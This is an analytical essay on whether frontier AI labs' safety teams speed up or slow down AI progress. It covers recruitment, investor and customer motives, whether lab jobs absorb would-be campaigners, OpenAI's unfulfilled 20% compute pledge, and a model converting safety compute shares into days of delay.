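The current workforce is very different. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees by the end of September 2026, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Three former employees were among those who told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. People who join a company heading for a trillion-dollar listing have many reasons to do so besides safety.

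Pay is another reason to join Anthropic. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* gives base salaries of $350,000 to $850,000 for staff software engineers. It also reports that Anthropic's interviewers ask candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the shares fell to zero. One candidate wrote anonymously that they would not be happy. Anthropic seems to ask this to find people who care about safety, but a candidate who cares mainly about money can guess which answer it wants.

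Figures on employee tenure don't help either, because recent hires lower the median however long they end up staying. The investor Paul Kedrosky put median tenure at Anthropic at about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026), but fast hiring could produce that number even if few people leave.

A commentary quoted in White's *Activity tagged "Anthropic"* claims that OpenAI lost "huge amounts of talent" to Anthropic, and that Anthropic lets researchers build extraordinary technology while seeing themselves as people who care about its dangers. The State of AI reports that Jacob Coxon, a capability researcher, joined Anthropic for its safety reputation, which fits this account. But he came from OpenAI, so he was already in the field.

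Stronger evidence would come from people who joined Anthropic despite higher offers elsewhere, especially if they said where they would have worked otherwise.

### Why investors paid

Anthropic's early funding is the clearest case of safety attracting money. It came partly from people associated with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to try to do the most good. Many of its members rank AI among the most neglected risks. The New Indian Express' *Five things to know about Anthropic* says that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn backed the first round. Sam Bankman-Fried later invested $500 million through his company FTX. If no lab had promised to be careful, some of this money might have gone to charity instead of a frontier lab.

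However, these investors were backing a whole company, led by people who had worked on safety at OpenAI. Their investment shows how much a safety-minded founding team can raise, which may be much more than an established lab gains from having a safety department.

Later backers had other reasons to invest. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft all sell computing power to Anthropic, so they get some of their investment back as sales, whatever they think of its safety team. Anthropic plans to spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. FTX's $500 million was about 0.4% of the $141.1 billion Anthropic had raised by the end of June 2026.

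Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion from its listing in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Buyers accepted unusual terms. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct affects and against its public purpose. A company the founders control holds 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. Investors may have accepted these terms because they trusted the founders to act responsibly. They may also have wanted a share of a fast-growing company enough to accept almost any terms.

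Comments from investors and analysts favour the second explanation. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) quotes Gavin Ezekowitz, an investment manager who expected Anthropic to capture a large slice of AI's economic benefits. His quoted remarks do not mention safety. PitchBook (2026), which analyses companies for investors, treated the mission mainly as a question of who would run the company. Before the filing, it gave Anthropic's governance a score of 8.0, but said the score could end up anywhere from 5.5 to 8.5, depending partly on whether the founders had control and whether an independent trust kept its powers.

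Anthropic's prospectus also plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, in thezvi's view. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, the prospectus describes safety work as "resource-intensive" and its returns as unclear. If Anthropic's managers had believed that investors would pay extra for a lab that might delay its products, they would have had a reason to emphasise those sacrifices.

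Other companies have raised similar sums without a comparable reputation. SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $75 billion in June, a total that rose to about $86 billion after its underwriters bought additional shares. xAI had two or three safety staff, by the second-hand count given earlier. But SpaceX also launches rockets, so its listing does not show what investors would pay for xAI alone.

Meta and DeepSeek are even less useful comparisons because neither had to reassure outside investors to start building models. Meta can pay for AI out of its advertising profits, and DeepSeek began with money from a Chinese hedge fund.

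A fair test would compare two labs that differed only in their safety teams, or one lab before and after it lost its team. The closest example of a lab losing its team is OpenAI, which dissolved its superalignment team in 2024 and still had one of the two highest-scoring models on Epoch's index in 2026. But OpenAI kept other safety staff and later expanded their work, so this is only a partial test of whether a safety reputation matters.

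It is also unclear whether extra investment has changed Anthropic's pace. At the end of June 2026, it still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, nearly as much as it had ever raised. If investors had given it 10% less, it would still have had more than $117 billion. The money may matter more in future. Anthropic has agreed to spend about $800 billion on computing power, by thezvi's count, and suppliers are more willing to sign such contracts with a customer that has cash reserves.

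### What customers pay for

Some customers may value safety only as reliability. A business that uses Claude to process invoices wants a model that follows instructions and does not invent figures, but it may not care whether the developer worries about human extinction. When safety training makes Claude more reliable, the extra sales come from the technique, which the earlier sections covered. Counting those sales again as an effect of reputation would exaggerate the safety team's effect.

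Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier, Moran reports. Much of the revenue comes from customers who use its models to write code, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes the company's lead largely to its early focus on business customers.

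The timing also makes reputation an unlikely cause of the growth. Anthropic has had a reputation for safety since it was founded, but its revenue rose thirteenfold in a single year, the same year some prominent safety researchers turned against it. When growth slowed in the third quarter, thezvi attributed the slowdown mainly to Anthropic's models being less useful than competitors' models. Its reputation may still have helped Anthropic win customers who were choosing between similar products.

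Some customers want safeguards to interrupt their work less often. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September 2026, Anthropic told customers its new models would step in 85% less often on medical and biology questions, and that some users would see about 60% fewer interruptions related to cybersecurity. Anthropic was using fewer interruptions as a selling point, though more accurate safeguards could reduce interruptions without letting through a larger number of dangerous requests.

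Customers also care about price. The head of one technology company told Axios that businesses switching to cheaper models was an "existential" risk (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026). Customers who would switch to save money are not paying much extra for a developer's views on catastrophic risk.

Anthropic also depends on a few very large buyers. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that two customers provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, and that many people believe they are SpaceX and Microsoft. If so, one of its largest customers owns a rival lab with almost no safety staff, and Anthropic's larger safety staff is probably not why that customer buys Claude.

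A reputation for restraint can also put off a large customer. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, The New Indian Express reports. The dispute was about permitted uses, so it isn't evidence of how customers respond to a safety team's research.

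The State of AI argues that talk of existential risk has worked as "product differentiation" for Anthropic. That may be true of some buyers, such as a hospital that has to justify its choice of supplier to a regulator. But the sales figures fit the simpler explanation that most customers wanted a model that was good at their work.

### New resources and resources moved between labs

Attracting people and money to one lab speeds up the whole field only if they would not otherwise have gone to another lab. A researcher who leaves OpenAI for Anthropic does not change the total number of frontier researchers, but a physicist who would otherwise have stayed at a university adds to it. Similarly, an investment adds to the money available for AI if the investor would otherwise have bought government bonds, but not if they would have funded another lab.

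An exception can arise when a researcher moves between labs that contribute unequally to the frontier. A move from the fifth-place lab to the leader may bring the next record-breaking model forward, and a move the other way may delay it.

None of the people in the example at the start of this section would otherwise have worked in frontier AI, but there are few of them. They equal 2.5% of the lab's researchers, or about 0.8% of all frontier researchers if the lab employs a third of the total. If progress rises with the square root of the number of researchers, they speed it up by about 0.4%, so a milestone four years away would arrive six days sooner. If all of them would have worked in frontier AI anyway, the effect would be close to zero.

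Money that reaches one lab can also help another. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion for computing power by 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once all of it is running. Investors who chose Anthropic for its caution are therefore helping to fund the owner of xAI, while Anthropic gets to use chips that xAI might have used itself.

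Safety teams may bring in more new money by protecting the reputation of the whole industry. Anthropic warns investors that a serious incident at any frontier lab could lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. If safety teams prevent such incidents, every lab keeps customers and investors who might otherwise have left AI. Nobody has measured this effect, and it depends on the teams preventing accidents, not just making labs look safe.

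### Whether outsiders notice good safety work

Remmelt Ellen, the campaigner who accuses labs of "safety-washing", argued in a discussion of his post that safety research mostly improves how safe people think AI systems are, rather than how safe they are. His reason was that nobody can make general-purpose models safe while labs are scaling them up so fast. People who feel reassured, he said, let the labs keep growing.

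A commenter doubted that better research would reassure anyone, because he thought investors and regulators would struggle to tell a first-rate safety team from one that other researchers had a low opinion of. Ellen called this "a fair argument" and said he would think about it.

The commenter also suggested that staff who monitored dangerous capabilities well could make outsiders more worried by showing them a problem in time. Ellen expected the opposite, because a company that says its AI may become powerful enough to need a special team to watch it is also telling customers that the AI is impressive.

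Anthropic's listing gives Ellen's reply some support. The company devoted 93 of its filing's 335 pages to risks, including possible threats to humanity's existence, and then raised a record sum. The founders presented the offering as a step towards reducing those risks. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, said in CBS News's *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety. But investors expect warnings in a prospectus, and these were mostly general. Evidence that a particular product was about to cause serious harm might have worried investors much more.

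If the commenter is right that outsiders cannot judge quality, a lab gets most of the reputational benefit simply from having a safety team, and the hundredth researcher adds little, however good their work. Another commenter, on *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, argued that if a skilled and concerned researcher refuses a job, the lab will hire someone less skilled and the safety-washing will continue slightly less effectively.

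### Job listings as an endorsement

Ellen also accused 80,000 Hours of improving labs' reputations by advertising their jobs. 80,000 Hours described the jobs on its board as "handpicked" to help readers tackle the world's most pressing problems, and they included prompt engineering and IT support. Ellen believed that more than half of the board's users knew little about the possible harms of working at a lab. He suggested putting a link to advice on those harms just above each job's button.

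80,000 Hours removed one of the jobs he had complained about, a software engineering post, because it seemed more focused on capabilities than the original advertisement had. It kept most of the others. A commenter then asked its staff whether their recommendations created a "halo effect", in which people who trust 80,000 Hours come to think well of the labs too. He also asked whether having more safety-minded people inside the labs outweighed that drawback.

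An endorsement from a careers charity is unlikely to influence Amazon or a pension fund. It could matter more for recruitment, because the charity's readers want to do good and many might otherwise have worked on global health or climate change. So a capability engineer who finds a job through the charity's job board is more likely to be new to AI than one Anthropic hires from OpenAI. But the board would have to send many people to make a visible difference to a company with about 5,300 employees.

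By late 2026, part of the safety community no longer approved of Anthropic. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely "to get everyone killed". More than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day it went public. Investors bought the shares anyway, so Anthropic no longer seems to need the community's approval to raise money. That approval probably mattered more in 2021, when Anthropic had no product and recruited most of its staff from the community.

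## Whether safety jobs keep people from campaigning to slow AI

The people who joined Anthropic from the AI safety community in 2021 were among those most likely to campaign against a company like it. People who want to halt AI development argue that labs still hire many of those most worried about AI, who then stop opposing the labs in public (the absorption claim). Hiring them speeds up AI only if enough of them would otherwise have campaigned and their campaigning would have slowed the labs.

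### Who makes the claim

Holly Elmore runs Pause AI US, which campaigns to halt AI development. In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (2025), she told lab employees to quit. She doubted they were making the labs any safer, but thought the real harm was that "working for AI labs keeps EAs [effective altruists] from speaking out about AI danger". In 2016 she had favoured getting safety people into OpenAI. She changed her mind after ChatGPT's release, when an AI race was clearly under way and she thought safety staff had lost whatever influence they had.

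Elmore says some people who have never worked at a lab also stay quiet, because they hope a lab will hire them, want to cooperate with people who work there, or have friends who think well of the labs. If she is right, the number of safety staff understates how many people the labs keep from campaigning, since each job may have several applicants who are careful about what they say.

In a reply to her post, Owen Cotton-Barratt agreed that this effect could exist, though it seemed to him stronger among people who wanted jobs in AI policy. He thought her argument showed that some people should keep their distance from the labs, but not that everyone should.

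When Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025, Elmore called him a "sellout", according to *The moral critic of the AI industry*. In Shapira's *Holly Elmore exposes AI doom enablers*, Elmore said, "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic."

Carlsmith is a poor example of a safety job keeping someone from campaigning to slow AI. He had worked for a grantmaking organisation, not a campaign. About four months after announcing the move, he published the essay described earlier, in which he supported efforts to slow AI.

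### Pay, shares and colleagues

Some lab employees find it hard to give up their pay, and their contracts often reward them for staying through the first few years. 80,000 Hours says some therefore stay longer than they think they should, an effect known as "golden handcuffs". If they planned to speak out after leaving, they also stay quiet for longer.

Jacob Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned, two months before any of them would have vested, or become his to keep (Mills, 2026, in *Scoop*). He criticised OpenAI even though he still owned shares in it. His case shows that a person can criticise a lab while owning its shares, but it doesn't show how many others stay quiet because of theirs.

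Mills adds that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and presumably left after their shares vested. If so, shares delay criticism more than they prevent it, although a delay of a few years matters a lot when AI is improving this fast. Anthropic's stock market listing may have weakened this deterrent, because employees who can sell their shares have less to lose by criticising the company.

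Some people 80,000 Hours spoke to warned that lab employees may also change their minds about AI's risks simply because of the people they work with. 80,000 Hours thought a complete reversal was unlikely, because the leading companies take the risks at least somewhat seriously.

A commenter on Elmore's post suspected that almost everyone expects to influence their colleagues more than their colleagues influence them, which can't be true of everyone. He suggested that people who take lab jobs should spend much less than they earn, keep friends outside the company, and announce in advance what would make them reconsider.

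Remmelt Ellen thinks working long hours among equally well-paid colleagues impairs researchers' judgement. His example in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* is a lab researcher who offered to read his outline of the problem of controlling AI and never got round to it. This suggests the researcher was busy, but it is hardly evidence that the job had changed their views. A commenter on the piece argued that employees also influence the company, which will come to take the danger more seriously if they keep warning of disaster.

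### Agreements not to criticise

Before May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements. According to 80,000 Hours, people who signed could not criticise the company or even acknowledge that the agreement existed. OpenAI dropped the practice after a public outcry. Because the agreements were secret, former employees' silence before then is weak evidence of what they thought.

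In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements still kept them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies themselves. The Hill reports that six of them withheld their names. The signatories asked labs not to make any agreement that forbids criticism over risks. They also wanted protection from retaliation, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

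Confidentiality agreements normally protect a company's information, so they restrict whistleblowers more than campaigners. An employee doesn't need inside information to say that AI is moving too fast, as they would to reveal that a lab skipped a safety test.

After OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement agreements, only thirteen people signed a letter. If the agreements had been holding back a large number of critics, more should have spoken up. But the letter is a poor guide to how many employees wanted AI to slow down, because it was about the right to speak and some employees may still have feared retaliation.

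### Whether a careful lab opposes slowing down

A whole company might also weaken the case for slowing AI. In an online discussion in 2023, a critic argued that a careful lab ends up opposing a slowdown because it has to attract investors and talented staff, which is difficult if it says loudly that AI should slow down until it is provably safe.

The critic also thought that a careful lab at the frontier makes its rivals hurry, and guessed that Anthropic's existence had brought very powerful AI three to five months closer, mostly by pushing OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 sooner.

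The writer whose proposals the critic discussed agreed that a careful lab could make its rivals hurry, but expected the effect to be small in a field with many companies, since they would all face plenty of pressure anyway. Releasing a product some months early also does not necessarily bring powerful AI forward by as many months. A lab does not have to oppose regulation that applies to its competitors too, and large companies in other industries have supported rules that slowed them down.

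The critic replied that few companies were at the frontier, since only OpenAI and Anthropic had released models that good. Labs also spoke of slowing down as something for the distant future, even though most of their staff expected powerful AI within five years.

Events in 2026 support both sides. In June, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Investors still paid a record sum for its shares in November, so a lab can make such a call without losing investors. But the pause Anthropic proposed would also bind its rivals, and shareholders might have reacted very differently if it had promised to slow down on its own.

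### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 a few days later, according to Willison. The signers warned that automated AI research could advance faster than people can understand or control, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

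In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved the list of signers that day. The list included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed. So did senior safety staff at all four companies, including Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google. Carlsmith and Coxon also signed.

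Most signers were probably not safety staff. Anthropic had 533 signers, more than four times the 119 safety staff that Glass.ai counted there in March. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pre-training at Anthropic, wrote that AI models were doing more of his team's work every month and that it seemed prudent to have a way to slow down.

thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes an estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed by that evening, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. The estimate uses headcounts from LinkedIn, which add up to more than twice Glass.ai's total for four labs, so the true shares may be higher.

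The statement does not call for a stop or even a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The signers wanted governments to have the means to slow AI and left open whether governments should use them. By contrast, more than 50,000 people have signed the Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, according to *AISN 65 measuring automation and superintelligence*. Nate Soares of MIRI accused the lab employees of "softpedaling" the danger. thezvi partly agreed, but thought stronger wording would have attracted fewer signatures.

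Some signers went much further in their own comments, which akrolsmir also saved. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently need a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called it "insane and suicidal" to build AI smarter than humans without knowing how to control it. Both used their names, so a lab job does not stop everyone from speaking bluntly. Others wanted less, such as Jeremy Hadfield, also at Anthropic, who did not think the current pace was dangerous yet.

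The statement is still a weak test of the absorption claim, because signing it did not mean opposing an employer. Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signers, nearly a quarter, stayed anonymous. Some may have wanted to avoid attention. But if others feared for their careers, even more employees would presumably hesitate to support a campaign their company opposed.

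### Researchers who left and spoke out

When Coxon resigned six weeks later, he asked for more than the statement had. He urged lab researchers to "call for different conditions" and said slowing the race might require agreements between labs or a temporary industry-wide ban on some advances, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. He also said many executives and senior researchers expressed fear in private but softened their language in the press.

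His colleagues' reactions support that account. "It's what we've all been saying," one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat quoted in The Irish Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). "It's just public-facing now." This is some of the best evidence for absorption, because it suggests that employees had long shared a serious worry and mostly kept it among themselves.

But some people spoke publicly and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026). Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reports that hours before Coxon's posts, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, publicly wondered whether things were moving too fast.

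Employees also campaigned inside the labs. Six people told The Irish Times that staff were urging top executives to pause development until it had proper safeguards. That week, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. Both companies had already endorsed the July statement, so their leaders might have said much the same without Coxon. Still, employees can make their case directly to executives, which few outside campaigners can do.

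Worried researchers who leave a lab do not necessarily become campaigners. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reports that two researchers resigned publicly within a week of each other in February 2026. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, an issue that has little to do with the pace of AI. Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic's head of safeguards research, warned that "the world is in peril", but Financial Express reports that he left to write and to study poetry.

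### How many campaigners the labs may have absorbed

Glass.ai counted 373 safety staff at four labs. If, say, 10% of them would otherwise have campaigned full time to slow AI, these jobs have kept roughly 37 people from doing so.

Nobody has published a count of full-time campaigners to compare this with. PauseAI, one of the main groups, describes itself as a community of volunteers. Another 37 full-time campaigners would be a large addition if there are 100 now, and would more than double their number if there are only 30.

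However, some safety staff help the campaign by speaking out, either while working at a lab or after leaving. Suppose 5% of the 373 safety staff, about 19 people, do so. The last column of the table shows how many full-time campaigners each of them would have to match to make up for the campaigners lost to lab jobs. Apart from the staff count of 373, every figure behind these results is an assumption or is calculated from one.

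| Safety staff who would have campaigned | Campaigners absorbed | Increase if there are 100 now | Value each insider would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7 | 7% | 0.4 campaigners |
| 10% | 37 | 37% | 2 campaigners |
| 30% | 112 | 112% | 6 campaigners |

The first column matters most, but there is little evidence for it. Most safety researchers have technical skills and could do similar research at a university or a nonprofit, so the share who would have campaigned full time is probably closer to 2% than to 30%. Elmore could answer that hiring campaigners also silences people outside the labs. If two other people stayed quiet in the hope of a job for every campaigner a lab hired, the figures in the last three columns would triple.

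Insiders' warnings seem to carry unusual weight. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that after Coxon's posts spread, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. He pointed out that "the very people building this technology" admitted the danger. Sanders already wanted AI regulation, so Coxon may have changed only the timing. But the posts would have drawn far less attention if Coxon had never worked at a lab.

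Most insiders' warnings get little attention, so Coxon's famous resignation doesn't show how much a typical warning would help the campaign. Coxon was also not on a safety team. A commenter on Ellen's post expected companies to dismiss a safety researcher's warning more easily than an engineer's, because worrying is part of a safety researcher's job. If so, the safety staff in this estimate may help the campaign less than Coxon did.

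The effect of having more campaigners is also uncertain. Cotton-Barratt thought a pause was practically infeasible without a major change, such as near-consensus among scientists. Elmore replied that countries had agreed to nuclear non-proliferation treaties before. The writer Anton Leicht, quoted in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, feared that a mass movement would push unworkable proposals and make policy worse.

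If 37 more campaigners raised the chance of a one-year worldwide slowdown by one percentage point, they would delay AI by 3.65 days on average. That average is close to Christiano's guess of a few days for his own work at OpenAI, but it combines a 1% chance that the extra campaigners would delay AI by a year with a 99% chance that they would make no difference. Insiders would make up for the loss of these campaigners if their warnings raised the chance of a slowdown by the same amount.

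## Compute and staff taken from capability research

A safety team can slow AI progress by using compute and staff, even if it never objects to a launch. Its experiments run on chips that could be training a stronger model, and its researchers could be improving that model. How much progress slows depends on how much compute and staff time the team uses and on what the lab would otherwise do with them.

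### Who gives up the chips

Frontier labs use their computing power, or compute, mainly to run models for customers, to train stronger models and test ideas for improving them, and to do safety research. These uses compete because chips are scarce. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), reports that Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" in its stock market filing and says that demand has historically exceeded capacity.

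Gan compares two ways a lab could get more chips for safety work. If the lab takes chips that were serving customers, capability research keeps its share and reaches each new level of capability on the same date as before, so in principle the lab could double its safety spending without slowing down. If it takes them from capability research, customers keep their service but stronger models arrive later.

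In practice, taking chips from customers probably slows a lab a little. In Gan's model, compute grows at the same rate however much customers pay, but a real lab buys chips partly with revenue. If it turns customers away this year, it may have fewer chips next year.

A lab without a safety team might likewise use some of the freed chips to serve customers instead of for capability research. Gan cites one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to something other than serving paying customers. If that is typical, much of a safety team's compute would probably go to capability research.

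### What the labs have disclosed

Anthropic is the only frontier lab known to have published what share of its compute goes to safety. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that in a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research went to safety. That figure excludes compute used to serve customers. If all research, including safety, used 55% of the company's chips, safety used about 3.3% of the total.

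Anthropic called the 6% figure conservative because it counted work as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. The figure is therefore a low estimate of safety work but a reasonable measure of what capability research loses, since a project that serves both purposes takes little from it. The company also warned that some safety research depends more on people than on chips, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

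News reports disagree about what a second number, 12%, measures. Soni and Business Today describe it as safety's share of the compute used for research done by AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* instead says that AI-driven research of all kinds used 12% of the research compute. The articles agree on the 6%, so it is the better number to use, though it covers only 13 to 20 July. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to let independent evaluators monitor such figures.

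Information about staff is no better. The labs dispute Glass.ai's headcount, and the 2025 count covers only technical safety researchers. OpenAI has said how fast the time its researchers spend on safety is growing, but not what share of their total time that is.

Anthropic's safety staff may use less compute per person than its other researchers. Glass.ai counted about 4% of the workforce as safety staff. If a third of employees did research, safety staff were about 12% of the researchers but used 6% of the research compute. The headcount and the compute figure come from different months, and the one-third share is a guess, so the real gap could be much smaller.

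The other compute shares in this debate are assumptions or proposals. Gan assumes that 5% of a lab's total compute goes to safety. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which capability work takes 66% of a company's compute without a slowdown and 20% with one. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested reserving at least 25% of compute for published safety research and 70% for customers.

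Better disclosure would require agreement on what counts as capability work. Dean and Larsen propose that companies log each job's chip-hours, user, model and other details, then classify the jobs. They think strict auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. That would be accurate enough to check a cut from 66% to 20%, but the error could be as large as the whole safety share.

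### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made the best-known promise to devote compute to safety. Its *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a team, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, that would try to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" to the effort.

The pledge was smaller than it sounded because it covered only compute OpenAI had already secured, and a lab's compute grows quickly. If OpenAI had set aside a fifth of its July 2023 chips for four years and its total compute had doubled every six months, those chips would have been 5% of the total after one year and 1.25% after two.

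OpenAI never made clear how to calculate the compute it had pledged. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites one person familiar with the team, who said its members did not know whether to expect 20% or 5% each year. The pledge could also have meant 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

By any of these readings, the team seems to have received little. About half a dozen people told Kahn that it never had anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Its quarterly compute budget was far smaller than promised, and senior managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between budgets. The news site OODA Loop also relays a team member's account that OpenAI often denied requests for a fraction of the promised compute.

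These sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, the team's most influential advocate, voted to fire Sam Altman. Altman soon returned as chief executive, and Sutskever never came back to work at the company. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start.

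The team still published research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. But a source told Kahn that the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Leike resigned in May 2024, two days after Sutskever left. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

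OpenAI then told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would merge the team into its broader research. OpenAI presented this as a way to avoid separating safety researchers from their colleagues. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was open to that argument but thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority.

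OpenAI's Superalignment team took much less from capability research than the 20% of compute it was pledged. A pledge takes nothing from capability research until the safety team gets the chips, and the people deciding whether to hand them over also had products to launch.

### How many days the compute costs

Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a formula to convert a lab's share of research compute into an arrival date. The model covers a future period that starts with an AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

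In Gan's model, a lab at full speed gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers, and takes 18 months to get from one milestone to the other. The 18 months is the AI Futures Project's judgment, and the compute shares are assumptions. Gan did not fit the model to data from any lab, so its results illustrate the trade-off and are not forecasts.

The speed of capability research depends on how good the current model is at doing research and on how much compute the research gets:

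speed = research ability of the current model × (*x* × total compute)^ε

Here *x* is the share of compute that goes to capability research. The research elasticity, ε, determines how strongly speed responds to compute. Gan sets it to 0.5, so quadrupling the compute doubles the speed. Total compute doubles every six months, so if a lab keeps *x* fixed, the compute part of the formula doubles every twelve months.

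Reaching the second milestone takes a fixed amount of research. If *T* is the number of months a lab needs, then

e^(γ*T*) = 1 + (*x*₀ / *x*)^ε × (e^(γ*T*₀) − 1)

The full-speed values are *x*₀ = 50% and *T*₀ = 18 months, and γ is the elasticity multiplied by the growth rate of compute. The research ability of the current model drops out because the 18 months already reflects it. With Gan's numbers, the formula simplifies to

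2^(*T*/12) = 1 + √(0.5 / *x*) × 1.83

Gan does not use the formula to value a safety team, but it can be used that way. If the lab closes the team and gives the team's 5% of compute to capability research, *x* rises to 55%. The right-hand side becomes 2.74 and *T* falls to 17.5 months, so the second milestone arrives about 16 days earlier.

If the lab keeps the team and raises its share of compute from 5% to 20%, taking all the extra compute from capability research, *x* falls to 35%. The right-hand side becomes 3.19, and the passage takes 20.1 months, about two months longer than with a 5% share.

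The 16-day estimate assumes that customers get none of the freed compute. If the lab divided it between research and customers in the same proportion as its other compute, the saving would be about 9 days. Anthropic's disclosed share also gives a smaller saving, about 10 days for moving 6% of research compute from safety to capability. This holds whatever share of the company's chips goes to research, because the formula depends only on the ratio between the old and new research shares.

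The elasticity is a guess too, and changing it also changes γ. The results move by less than a factor of three:

| Research elasticity | Closing the safety team | Raising safety to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10 days earlier | 1.3 months later |
| 0.5 | 16 days earlier | 2.1 months later |
| 0.75 | 20 days earlier | 2.5 months later |
| 1 | 22 days earlier | 2.8 months later |

### Why the delay is smaller than the cut

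Cutting research's share of a lab's compute from 50% to 35% removes 30% of its research compute. If research speed also fell by 30% throughout, 18 months of progress would take 25.7 months, a delay of nearly eight months. But a lab that loses chips drops its least useful experiments first, so speed falls by less. With an elasticity of 0.5, it falls by only 16%, and the delay from the lost compute alone would be three and a half months.

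Growing compute reduces it further, to about two. A lab that is behind schedule does its later research with more chips than it would have had on schedule, so it makes up part of the delay.

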